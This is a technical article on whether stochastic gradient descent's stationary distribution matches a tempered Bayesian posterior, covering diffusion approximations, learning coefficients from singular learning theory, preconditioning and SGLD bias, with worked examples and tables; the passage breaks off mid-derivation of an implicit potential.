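# Does stochastic gradient descent sample from a Bayesian posterior? Stationary distributions, gradient noise and singular learning theory

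## Posteriors, SGD as a random process, and the learning coefficient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, its weights w, and a loss measures how badly it predicts each training example. SGD repeatedly picks a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short step in a direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Because the batches are random, two runs from the same starting point generally end at different weights.

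Bayesian statistics approaches the same problem by starting with a probability distribution over all possible weights and reweighting it by how well each setting explains the data. The result is a distribution, called the posterior, rather than a single w. SGD with a fixed step length usually keeps moving instead of settling at one point, and over a long run the weights it visits can also form a distribution. Whether that distribution is the posterior, or close to it, matters because Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory consists of theorems about posteriors, and researchers now apply its quantities to networks trained with SGD.

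### The posterior and its temperature

Suppose a network with weights w gives probability p(y|x,w) to the answer y on input x. Its average log-loss over n training examples is

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has this form. So does squared error, if the statistical model is the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Undoing the logarithm shows that the network assigns probability exp(−nL(w)) to all the training answers together. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by a prior density φ(w), which describes how plausible different weights seemed before seeing the data. The posterior is therefore proportional to φ(w)exp(−nL(w)).

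The tempered posterior adds one dial, the inverse temperature β:

p(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβL(w)).

At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. The family runs from the prior at β = 0 to concentration on the best-fitting weights as β goes to infinity (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). If two settings of the weights have equal prior density and their losses differ by 0.01, then with 1,000 examples the ordinary posterior favours the better one by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. At β = 0.1, each example counts as a tenth of an example, so the factor is e, about 2.7.

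Physicists write the same kind of density as exp(−L(w)/τ), a Gibbs distribution with temperature τ in units of loss. If the prior is flat, the tempered posterior is a Gibbs distribution with τ = 1/(nβ). The ordinary posterior, with β = 1, therefore has a very low temperature, such as τ = 0.00002 for 50,000 examples.

### SGD as a Markov chain

Write gₖ for the average gradient of the loss over the S examples in batch k, evaluated at the current weights. The SGD update with learning rate η is

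wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηgₖ.

If each batch is drawn independently, the next weights depend on the past only through the current weights, so SGD is a Markov chain. If η and S also stay constant, every step follows the same random rule and the chain is homogeneous. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) bases its analysis on this property. A stationary distribution is a distribution over weights that one more step leaves unchanged, even though any particular run still moves at every step. Because the distribution doesn't change, the average displacement per step must be zero, so the gradient ∇L must average to zero under it.

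The simplest example has one weight, the loss L(w) = ½aw², and gradient noise of constant variance σ². One step multiplies w by (1 − ηa) and adds noise of variance η²σ². A stationary variance v must then satisfy v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²σ², which gives

v = ησ² / (a(2 − ηa)).

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that with Gaussian noise the weights converge in distribution to a Gaussian with exactly this variance, provided 0 < ηa < 2.

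The condition on ηa excludes two cases in which no stationary distribution exists. If ηa exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from, and the weight diverges. If a is zero, nothing pulls the weight back, so it follows a random walk whose variance grows without bound.

Steep losses cause a third kind of failure. Take L(w) = w⁴, whose gradient is 4w³. Once w² exceeds 1/(2η), each gradient step lands farther from the minimum than the last. Shrinking η moves this threshold outward but never removes it, and Gaussian noise will eventually push w past it. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, collect such results for sampling algorithms that follow a gradient and add Gaussian noise. They point out that even a deep linear network (a product of N weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them) has a loss of degree 2N in its weights,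 so the standard global convergence guarantees do not cover it when N is above 1. SGD on a finite dataset is somewhat safer, since its noise is bounded wherever the weights are bounded, and a small η can keep a run inside the region where gradient steps are stable.

Positive results need assumptions that rule these cases out. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study smooth, strongly convex losses, whose curvature has a positive lower bound in every direction. They prove that the chain converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution if η is below 2 divided by the smoothness constant (an upper bound on the curvature) and the noise satisfies a regularity condition. The spread of this distribution is of order √η. Its mean is the minimizer when the loss is quadratic, but in general differs from the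 minimizer by order η. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) proves that a unique stationary distribution also exists for some non-convex losses, given a small enough step and suitable conditions on the loss and the noise.

Perko (2025) stresses in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* that practitioners shuffle the dataset, go through all of it, and start again, instead of drawing each batch independently. This also breaks the set-up, because the next batch depends on which examples the current pass has already used, so the Markov property fails from step to step. One repair is to look at the weights only once per pass. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) does this for a slightly perturbed version of reshuffled SGD and proves, under its assumptions, that the once-per-pass chain has a unique stationary distribution. Most of the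 theory still assumes independent batches.

### The diffusion approximation

Except in toy cases nobody can write down the stationary distribution of the discrete chain. The usual way forward is to replace it by a process in continuous time. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, derive the replacement as follows. Split the batch gradient into the full gradient ∇L and a random error with mean zero. If the gradient of one randomly chosen example has covariance C(w), averaging S independent examples divides that covariance by S. With T = η/S, the update becomes

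wₖ₊₁ − wₖ = −η∇L(wₖ) + √η · √(T C(wₖ)) ξₖ,

where ξₖ has mean zero and unit variance in every direction. Now let each step last a time η. A steady force moves a particle a distance proportional to the elapsed time, and Brownian motion moves it a distance proportional to the square root of the elapsed time. The two terms have exactly these sizes, which suggests the stochastic differential equation

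dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(T C(w)) dW,

with W a Brownian motion and the root a matrix square root. Learning rate and batch size now enter only through their ratio T. (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei had used a version with C held constant.)

Li and colleagues prove that over any fixed stretch of time, expectations under the equation and under SGD differ by at most a constant times η. This bound alone doesn't show that the equation and SGD have similar stationary distributions, which concern what happens after unlimited time. It also doesn't show that including the noise makes the approximation better. Perko notes that gradient flow, the same equation without the noise, achieves the same order of accuracy, because the variance the noise creates is itself of order η. Perko therefore calculated the size of the leading error for linear regression and found that the noisy equation is usually more accurate than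 gradient flow in that case.

A two-example dataset from Li and colleagues shows where the diffusion approximation works and where it fails. The examples have losses (w − 1)² − 1 and (w + 1)² − 1, which average to L(w) = w². With batches of one, the gradient noise is ±2 everywhere, so C = 4. The diffusion equation gives a Gaussian stationary distribution with variance η. The actual chain sends w to (1 − 2η)w ± 2η, with the sign chosen by a coin flip, and its stationary variance is η/(1 − η). Its stationary distribution approaches the Gaussian only as η shrinks. At η = 0.005 the two variances differ by half a percent. At η = 1/4 each step halves w, then adds or subtracts one half, and the stationary distribution is uniform between −1 and 1. At η = 1/3 the stationary distribution sits on a Cantor set, the fractal left after repeatedly deleting middle thirds, and has no density.

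To find stationary distributions of the diffusion, follow the density p(w,t) of a large cloud of independent runs. The Fokker–Planck equation keeps account of where the probability goes:

∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with J = −p∇L − (T/2) ∇·(C p).

J is the probability current, the net flow of probability through weight space. Its first term is the downhill drift. Its second term, whose i-th component is −(T/2) Σⱼ ∂(Cᵢⱼp)/∂wⱼ, is the spreading caused by noise. Stationarity requires only that ∇·J = 0, so that every region gains as much probability as it loses. J itself can be nonzero because probability can circulate without changing the density anywhere, just as water can circulate in a bath while its level stays the same.

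One case has a clean answer, and it is the benchmark for everything else. Suppose the noise has the same variance c in every direction and at every w, so that C = cI. Then

J = −p∇L − (Tc/2)∇p;

setting J = 0 gives ∇ log p = −(2/(Tc)) ∇L;

hence p(w) ∝ exp(−2L(w)/(Tc)).

This is a Gibbs distribution with τ = Tc/2. Matching the exponent to −nβL gives β = 2/(nTc). So with isotropic, constant noise, the diffusion samples from a tempered posterior with a flat prior, and the ratio of learning rate to batch size sets the temperature. In the one-weight example, the variance ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)) with σ² = c/S reduces to Tc/(2a) when ηa is small, which matches the variance of the Gibbs distribution for ½aw².

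Suppose, with made-up but ordinary numbers, that there are 50,000 examples, η = 0.1, S = 100 and c = 1. Then T = 0.001, τ = 0.0005 and β = 0.04, so the temperature is 25 times that of the ordinary posterior. Reaching β = 1 at the same learning rate would take batches of 2,500.

With a flat prior, the Gibbs distribution may not exist. If the loss has a valley that extends to infinity, exp(−L/τ) may have an infinite integral, as it does for the loss w₁²w₂² on the whole plane. Bounding the weight space avoids this problem, as does weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. Weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior whose width depends on τ.

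Physicists call this benchmark Langevin dynamics, in which the isotropic noise is added from outside. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the practical version, which samples a posterior approximately by taking minibatch gradient steps and adding Gaussian noise at each one. In plain SGD, the only noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews the evidence that in neural networks this noise depends strongly on both direction and w. When it does, the condition C = cI fails, and a Gibbs distribution is no longer guaranteed.

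### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

The shape of the loss matters as much as the gradient noise. In textbook statistics, the loss near a minimum is a quadratic bowl whose Hessian A (the matrix of second derivatives) has only positive eigenvalues. A minimum is degenerate when at least one eigenvalue is zero, and neural networks routinely have degenerate minima. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so the loss is exactly flat along that direction. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that for feedforward ReLU networks, the Hessian of the expected loss is degenerate at every setting of the weights that reproduces the true data distribution.

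With a zero eigenvalue, curvature no longer measures how much room there is around a minimum. Watanabe's theory counts volume instead. Take a minimum w₀ and ask how much of the surrounding weight space has loss within ε of L(w₀). As ε goes to zero this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m, a positive integer, is its multiplicity. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so good weights are plentiful.

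For L = w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For L = w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 shrinks the first interval to a quarter of its length and the second to half.

The same method works for a product of powers, such as L = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. By symmetry, the area where L < ε is four times the area in the quarter where both weights are positive. In that quarter, L < ε means w₁ < ε^(1/2)/w₂². When w₂ is below ε^(1/4), every w₁ up to 1 satisfies this, which contributes an area of ε^(1/4). For larger w₂, w₁ ranges from 0 to ε^(1/2)/w₂², and integrating that length from w₂ = ε^(1/4) to 1 contributes ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). The four quarters together have area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The same calculation for w₁²w₂² produces a logarithm.

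| Loss | Volume with L < ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2ε^(1/2)(2 + log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

When the loss is a product of even powers of the variables, λ is one divided by the largest power, and m is the number of variables with that power. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and degeneracy can only lower this. For a general loss, the exact calculation requires resolution of singularities, a change of variables from algebraic geometry that brings the loss locally into product form. This is infeasible for most real networks, but the answers are known for deep linear networks.

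*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the volume definition inside a small ball around a chosen minimum and calls the exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC can vary along a single flat valley. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, it is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 away from the origin, where the loss behaves like w₁², and 1/4 at every point on the line w₂ = 0. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) states the general rule that a region's coefficient is the smallest local value inside it.

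Strictly, Lau and colleagues define the LLC using the population loss, the average over the true data distribution, whereas SGD and the posterior both depend on the training loss L. The toy examples do not clearly separate the two losses. For real networks, the theory connects them only as n grows.

If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, then under a Gibbs distribution at low temperature τ the average excess loss, the amount by which L exceeds its minimum, is λτ. Each direction of a quadratic bowl contributes τ/2, and a quartic direction contributes τ/4. Lau and colleagues use this relation to estimate λ in large networks by sampling near a trained w₀ with SGLD at β = 1/log n, averaging the excess loss, and multiplying by nβ. For SGD itself, in the isotropic benchmark, the average excess loss would be λTc/2.

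That benchmark, the Gibbs form exp(−2L/(Tc)), can still hold at a degenerate minimum, where the second derivative vanishes, at least in one dimension. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, study convex losses that are flatter than quadratic at the minimum and no steeper than quadratic far away, with noise that persists at the minimum. They prove that the typical distance from a quartic minimum scales as η^(1/4), compared with η^(1/2) for a quadratic one. The Gibbs form predicts the same η^(1/4) scaling for L ∝ w⁴ at a fixed batch size. They also compute the stationary distribution exactly for a small problem, estimating the median of a distribution whose density vanishes there. As η shrinks, the density of the suitably rescaled weight z approaches one proportional to exp(−2z⁴), which is visibly different from a Gaussian of the same variance.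 The agreement with the Gibbs form depends on the noise not vanishing at the minimum, but it may vanish there in a network that fits all its training data perfectly.

Watanabe's theorems use λ to describe how a posterior behaves as n grows, including the model's free energy (minus the log of the data's probability averaged over the prior) and the error of predictions averaged over the posterior. With more data, most of the posterior can jump from a region of weight space with slightly higher loss but smaller λ to one with lower loss but larger λ. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) write in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that such jumps have been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that their relation to the stages seen in SGD training is conjectural. Levine likewise lists as a central open question whether the geometry that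 governs the posterior also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Watanabe's theorems describe a whole distribution as the sample size n grows, whereas a training run keeps n fixed, increases the number of steps, and produces a single w. Applying the theorems to SGD requires showing that, after a realistic number of steps, this w behaves like a draw from a tempered posterior at a specified temperature. The question remains what, if anything, the theorems imply about weights found by SGD when those conditions hold only in part.

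## Near a quadratic minimum: when constant-rate SGD matches the posterior

SGD is easiest to compare with a posterior near a non-degenerate minimum, where both distributions are approximately Gaussian with the same centre, so only their covariances need comparing. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, calculated SGD's covariance and asked which learning rate brings it closest to the posterior's. They extended the work to momentum, SGLD and averaged weights in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). The calculation supports a much narrower claim than that title suggests, because with a single learning rate an exact match needs isotropic noise, and a correct statistical model usually produces noise of a different shape.

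### Four assumptions and one equation

Take the prior to be flat, or fold −(1/n) log φ(w) into each example's loss, so that exp(−nL) is the whole posterior up to a constant. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei then assume four things about SGD once it has reached the neighbourhood of a minimum:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian. A batch gradient averages S independent terms, so the central limit theorem makes this plausible when S is large.
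2. The noise covariance C is constant over the region that SGD visits.
3. The steps are small enough for the diffusion approximation to hold.
4. The loss in that region is quadratic, L(w) = ½wᵀAw, and every eigenvalue of A is positive. (This places the minimum at w = 0.)

The diffusion equation then becomes

dw = −Aw dt + √(TC) dW.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which combines a linear pull towards a point with constant noise. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. To find the covariance Σ, follow the average of wwᵀ over a short time dt. The pull reduces it by (AΣ + ΣA)dt and the noise increases it by TC dt. In a stationary distribution these cancel, so

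ΣA + AΣ = TC.

With one weight this gives Σ = Tc/(2a), the small-step variance from the previous section. With several weights, the solution in the eigenvector basis of A is Σᵢⱼ = TCᵢⱼ/(aᵢ + aⱼ), where aᵢ is the curvature along axis i, so the distribution is wider along axes with more noise relative to curvature.

Near a non-degenerate minimum, the four assumptions hold jointly in the limit of small steps. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start SGD at such a minimum, keep the batch size fixed and let η go to zero. They prove, without assuming Gaussian noise, that the displacement divided by √T converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process over any fixed time interval. They do not prove that the full nonlinear algorithm has a stationary distribution, so using the equation to describe long-run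 behaviour is still an approximation.

The posterior is a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹/n. Putting this in place of Σ turns the left side of the equation into (2/n)I, so SGD matches the posterior exactly when

TC = (2/n)I.

For a posterior at inverse temperature β, the right side becomes 2/(nβ) times I. In both cases, it does not depend on A. The previous section showed that isotropic noise is sufficient for SGD to sample from a tempered posterior, and in a quadratic bowl it is also necessary.

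### The best learning rate, and a preconditioner

When the noise isn't isotropic, one can still look for the learning rate that does the least damage. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from SGD's distribution q to the posterior p. This is the average of log(q/p) under q, in units of nats. It is zero when the two agree. For Gaussians with the same centre and D weights,

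KL(q‖p) = ½[n Tr(AΣ) − log det(nAΣ) − D].

Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = T Tr(C)/2. Since Σ is proportional to T, the log-determinant is D log T plus a constant. The divergence is therefore

KL(q‖p) = (nT/4) Tr(C) − (D/2) log T + constant.

Setting the derivative to zero gives T = 2D/(n Tr(C)), or

η* = 2(S/n) · D/Tr(C).

Tr(C)/D is the average noise variance per weight, so η* decreases with gradient noise and increases with batch size. At η*, the average excess loss under SGD, ½Tr(AΣ), equals the posterior's, D/(2n). The two distributions can still spread out in different directions if the noise has the wrong shape, because η* matches only their average loss.

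A preconditioner can correct the shape. It is a matrix P that replaces the scalar learning rate, so that the update becomes wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − Pgₖ. The covariance equation changes to

PAΣ + ΣAP = PCP/S.

If P = (2S/n)C⁻¹, the right side becomes (2/n)P, and Σ = A⁻¹/n solves the equation. Mandt and colleagues therefore obtain the exact posterior under the four assumptions. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shortens the steps in noisy directions just enough to make the noise covariance proportional to P. Langevin dynamics has the same balance between noise and pull toward the minimum when its speed differs by direction.

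The obstacle is the size of C, which has 10¹² entries for a model with a million weights. A simpler approximation keeps only the diagonal and gives weight k the learning rate 2S/(nCₖₖ). This resembles AdaGrad and RMSProp, two common optimizers that rescale each weight's step using its past squared gradients. But those methods divide by a square root, so the balance fails even when C is diagonal.

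Momentum offers no such correction. It keeps a velocity u and applies the updates u ← (1 − μ)u − ηg and w ← w + u, where μ is a damping coefficient between 0 and 1. Each gradient g goes on moving the weights after the step in which it appears. Its total effect is −ηg(1 + (1 − μ) + (1 − μ)² + …) = −(η/μ)g. Signal and noise grow by the same factor, and Mandt and colleagues find

ΣA + AΣ = (T/μ)C.

With μ = 0.1 the covariance is ten times larger than without momentum and has the same shape. Reducing η tenfold restores the original distribution.

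### A correct model gives SGD the wrong shape

The shape of C is known when the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the true data distribution. At that setting, for log-loss, the covariance of the one-example gradient equals the Hessian of the expected loss.

The reason is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one at every w, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. Written in terms of log p, that derivative is the expected outer product of the gradient with itself plus the expected second derivative of log p. The first term therefore equals minus the second, and statisticians call this value the Fisher information. With a large training set, C ≈ A near the minimum. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman stress that this identity depends on the model being correct; in general, C and A differ.

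Putting C = A into the covariance equation gives AΣ + ΣA = TA, which has the solution

Σ = (T/2)I.

SGD's stationary distribution has the same variance in every direction, whatever the curvature. The gradient pulls the weights back more strongly in sharper directions, but the variance of the gradient noise is larger in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The posterior's covariance is A⁻¹/n, which is wide in flat directions and narrow in sharp ones. The two distributions therefore match only if the curvature is the same in every direction.

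If a model has two weights and A = C = diag(100, 1), then Tr(C) = 101, the best T is 4/(101n), and SGD's variance is 0.0198/n in both directions.

| Distribution | Variance × n, sharp direction | Variance × n, flat direction | KL to posterior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| SGD at η* | 0.0198 | 0.0198 | 1.6 |
| SGD at the reverse-KL rate | 0.505 | 0.505 | 22.9 |
| SGD with P = (2S/n)C⁻¹ | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

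At η*, SGD's variance is about twice the posterior's in the sharp direction and one fiftieth of it in the flat direction. The average excess loss is 1/n for both SGD and the posterior, but the posterior splits it equally between the two directions, while SGD has 99% of it in the sharp direction.

The reverse-KL row shows how much the best learning rate depends on the measure. KL(q‖p) penalizes SGD heavily for visiting weights that are improbable under the posterior and only mildly for missing probable ones, so minimizing it favours a small learning rate. KL(p‖q) reverses these penalties. For KL(p‖q), Mandt and colleagues derive the rate 2(S/n)·Tr(C⁻¹)/D when A and C share eigenvectors. Here that rate is 25 times larger than η*. The larger error is now in the sharp direction, where the variance is 50 times too large, while the variance in the flat direction is half the right size.

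Changing the temperature of the target doesn't help. The divergence depends on T and β only through their product, so 1.6 nats is the minimum for every tempered posterior. Changing the batch size doesn't help either, because it rescales the noise without altering its shape. For C = A in general, the minimum is

KL = (D/2) log(arithmetic mean of the curvatures / geometric mean of the curvatures).

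It grows with the number of weights. If half the curvatures are 100 and half are 1, it is 0.8 nats per weight, or about 800,000 nats for a million weights.

Misspecifying the noise in the data does not necessarily make the cloud's shape match the posterior's. In least-squares regression with the right regression function but the wrong residual variance, C is a multiple of A, so the cloud is still a sphere.

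Differences between SGD's distribution and the posterior can be hard to see in a small example. A teaching page, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, fits the mean and standard deviation of 200 draws from a normal distribution, using η = 0.1 and batches of 10. It overlays SGD's path on the posterior and calls the approximation excellent. SGD updates the mean and the log standard deviation, and the loss has curvatures close to 1 and 2 in these parameters. By the covariance equation, SGD's variance should be about equal to the posterior's for the mean and about double it for the log standard deviation, a divergence of only 0.15 nats. The page also describes the result as a Gibbs distribution in L, which is true of the isotropic covariance it derives only when the curvatures are equal.

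Averaging the weights along the run does recover the posterior's shape in the well-specified case. Consecutive SGD iterates are more strongly correlated in flat directions, where the gradient is weaker, so their average varies more there. Over a long window of K steps, the average has covariance close to A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(KS). If C = A and the window is one pass through the data, K = n/S, this equals the posterior covariance, A⁻¹/n. For one pass to be long enough, the iterates must decorrelate within it even in the flattest direction, so n/S must be large compared with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

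Mandt and colleagues tested this on artificial linear-regression data with 10 weights and 10,000 examples. They used batches of 10 and averaged over windows of 1,000 steps, or one pass through the data. The covariance of these averages closely matched the posterior covariance, with a slight bias in the smallest variance. So an average over a pass can behave like a posterior draw even when a single endpoint does not.

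### Langevin noise at a constant learning rate

SGLD seems to avoid the problem by adding isotropic noise of the right size. Its update is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηgₖ + √(2η/n) ξₖ,

with ξₖ a standard Gaussian vector. But the minibatch noise is still there. The covariance equation now has two sources on its right side:

AΣ + ΣA = (2/n)I + TC.

Because the equation is linear, its solution is the sum of the solutions for each noise source. SGLD's covariance is the posterior's covariance A⁻¹/n plus the covariance of plain SGD at the same learning rate, so it is too large at any constant rate above zero. The excess is small only if TC is small compared with 2/n, which for isotropic noise requires a learning rate far below η*.

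With the numbers from the previous section (50,000 examples, η = 0.1, S = 100 and isotropic noise of variance 1), plain SGD's covariance is 25 times the posterior's and SGLD's is 26 times. In the two-weight example at η*, SGLD is closer to the posterior than SGD is. Its variance is three times the posterior's in the sharp direction, where the minibatch noise is strongest, and 2% too large in the flat one, which gives a divergence of 0.44 nats. The excess variance also matters for estimates of the LLC, which rely on SGLD samples.

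Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove that for smooth, strongly convex losses the problem gets worse with more data if η and S stay fixed. The posterior narrows in proportion to 1/n while the minibatch contribution stays about the same, so SGLD's stationary distribution approaches that of SGD. They checked this with a two-weight logistic regression on 100 to 100,000 simulated examples, averaging over 100 runs. The distance between the mean of the samples and the minimizer shrank as 1/n for Langevin dynamics with full gradients, but levelled off for SGLD and SGD.

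One remedy takes each example's gradient and subtracts that example's gradient at a reference point near the minimum, which cancels most of the minibatch noise there. Brosse and colleagues prove that this version approaches the posterior as n grows. The method requires finding the minimum beforehand, and their proof assumes there is only one. For nearly Gaussian posteriors, *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) instead suggests reducing the added noise so that the total, including the minibatch noise, has the intended covariance. This can work only if the minibatch noise is smaller than the intended total in every direction.

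### What the experiments measured

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three public datasets. They used linear regression for wine quality (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression for skin segmentation (245,057 examples, 3 features). The batch size was 100 for the linear regressions and 10,000 for the logistic regression. They set the learning rate by the formula for η*, recorded the iterates, and compared their covariance with the solution of the covariance equation. The two agreed closely when projected onto the widest and narrowest directions of the posterior. For the wine data, they also compared the full 11-by-11 matrices, which also matched closely.

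This agreement supports the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck approximation. To test separately whether the resulting distribution resembles the posterior, they fitted a Gaussian to each method's iterates and computed its KL divergence to a Gaussian approximation of the posterior.

| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
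| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD, largest stable rate | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |

The full preconditioner reduces the divergence by a factor of between 27 and 560. The diagonal one helps little, and on the skin data it increases the divergence. Mandt and colleagues conclude that the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise that sampling algorithms add. But these models are small, and a network would have to use the diagonal preconditioner or something similar, so the full preconditioner's gains would be the hardest to get in practice.

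The wine figure is about what the theory predicts. If C = A, 18.7 nats across 11 weights means that the arithmetic mean of the curvatures is 30 times the geometric mean, which is unremarkable for correlated features. The protein figure is too large for the theory to explain alone. At exactly η*, the formula for the divergence reduces to −½ log det(nAΣ). To reach 1,000 nats with eight weights, SGD's variances would have to be too small by a factor of about e²⁵⁰ in geometric mean, which no real dataset would produce. Part of the gap must come from something outside the formula, such as a learning rate that missed its target, a run that had not converged in the flat directions, or steps too large for the diffusion approximation. The protein result is therefore poor evidence for the size of the shape error, although it shows how badly SGD with a single learning rate can match the posterior.

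### Corrections for finite steps

The exact one-weight calculation in the previous section carries over to several weights. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman give the equation for the discrete process,

Σ = (I − ηA)Σ(I − ηA) + (η²/S)C,

which has a unique solution if η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. Expanding the product gives AΣ + ΣA = TC + ηAΣA, so the continuous equation leaves out the last term.

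With isotropic noise of variance v per step, a direction of curvature a has the one-weight variance again, which can also be written

η²v / (1 − (1 − ηa)²).

Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) use the same expression with v = 1 in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* to estimate how small a learning rate must be to keep SGD near a minimum. The variance it gives exceeds the continuous-time value, ηv/(2a), by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/2). For curvatures 100 and 1 and η = 0.01, that factor is 2 in the sharp direction and 1.005 in the flat one. The flat direction then has about 50 times the variance of the sharp direction, whereas a Gibbs distribution in L would have 100 times. Large steps therefore make SGD's stationary distribution differ from the Gibbs distribution even when the noise is isotropic.

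If C = A instead, the variance along axis i is T/(2 − ηaᵢ). With the same η, the sharp direction has about twice the variance of the flat one, whereas the posterior has less variance in the sharp direction.

Sampling without replacement within a batch has a smaller effect, in the opposite direction. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman show that it multiplies the noise covariance by 1 − S/n, a 4% reduction for the skin data. The noise disappears when the batch is the whole dataset. All these formulas treat the noise as independent of w, but in regression the curvature also varies from batch to batch, which adds noise that grows with distance from the minimum.

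### Which assumptions fail in deep networks

At the degenerate minima of deep networks, A is not positive definite. Nearly flat directions are also a problem, because in a direction of curvature a, SGD takes on the order of 1/(ηa) steps to lose its dependence on the initial weights. At η = 0.1 and a = 0.0001, that is 100,000 steps, or 200 passes through 50,000 examples in batches of 100. Many directions will be even flatter, and in those the weights at the end of training still depend on the initial weights, regardless of the stationary distribution.

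The preconditioner requires C to be invertible, which Mandt and colleagues assume. But C is the covariance of n gradient vectors, so its rank is at most n − 1, and it has no inverse when a network has more weights than training examples. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a little isotropic noise to give C full rank, which modifies ordinary SGD.

Even η*, the learning rate that would match the posterior's average loss, may be so large that SGD diverges. In a caricature of a network with a million weights and C ≈ A, ten directions share a large curvature h and the rest have almost none. The average noise variance is then h/100,000, so η* = 200,000(S/n)/h. Stability requires η < 2/h, so S/n must be below 1/100,000. With 50,000 examples, even a batch of one is too large, and SGD diverges at η*.

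The assumption of constant noise is also doubtful. C can shrink to zero at a minimum that fits every training example, and small batches can produce noise that is far from Gaussian. Practitioners usually reduce the learning rate during training, so T changes before the slow directions have time to adjust.

The quadratic approximation fails even in tiny models if they are degenerate. The second example in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* mixes a normal distribution centred at 0 with one centred at b, which has weight a. The mixture doesn't depend on b when a = 0, or on a when b = 0. With 200 data points, the loss has its minimum at a = 0.49, b = 0.14, which is where the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck theory would centre SGD's distribution. SGD's average over one long run was instead a = 0.31, b = 0.20, much closer to the posterior mean of a = 0.34, b = 0.24 than to the minimum.

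## Noise that differs by direction: a different potential and a circulating flow

When a correct statistical model has a quadratic minimum, SGD's stationary distribution is close to spherical, whatever the curvature of the loss L. Such a distribution is usually not a Gibbs distribution in L, but it could be one in some other function. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, construct that function and argue that SGD also circulates around its contours. Either claim can hold without the other, because the first concerns which weights SGD visits and the second concerns the order in which it visits them.

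### The implicit potential

Suppose that the diffusion dw = −∇L dt + √(TC) dW has a stationary density p. Set τ = T/2 and define the implicit potential

Φ(w) = −τ log p(w),

so that p ∝ exp(−Φ/τ) by construction. With isotropic noise C = cI, the Gibbs benchmark gives Φ = L/c. With C = A in a quadratic bowl, Φ = ½|w|², which is a round bowl even if L is a long narrow one.

Putting p into the formula for the probability current gives J = pj, where

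j = −∇L + C∇Φ − (T/2)∇·C.

Here ∇·C is the vector with components Σⱼ ∂Cᵢⱼ/∂wⱼ, which is zero if the noise doesn't depend on w. Rearranging splits the downhill drift in two:

−∇L = [−C∇Φ + (T/2)∇·C] + j.

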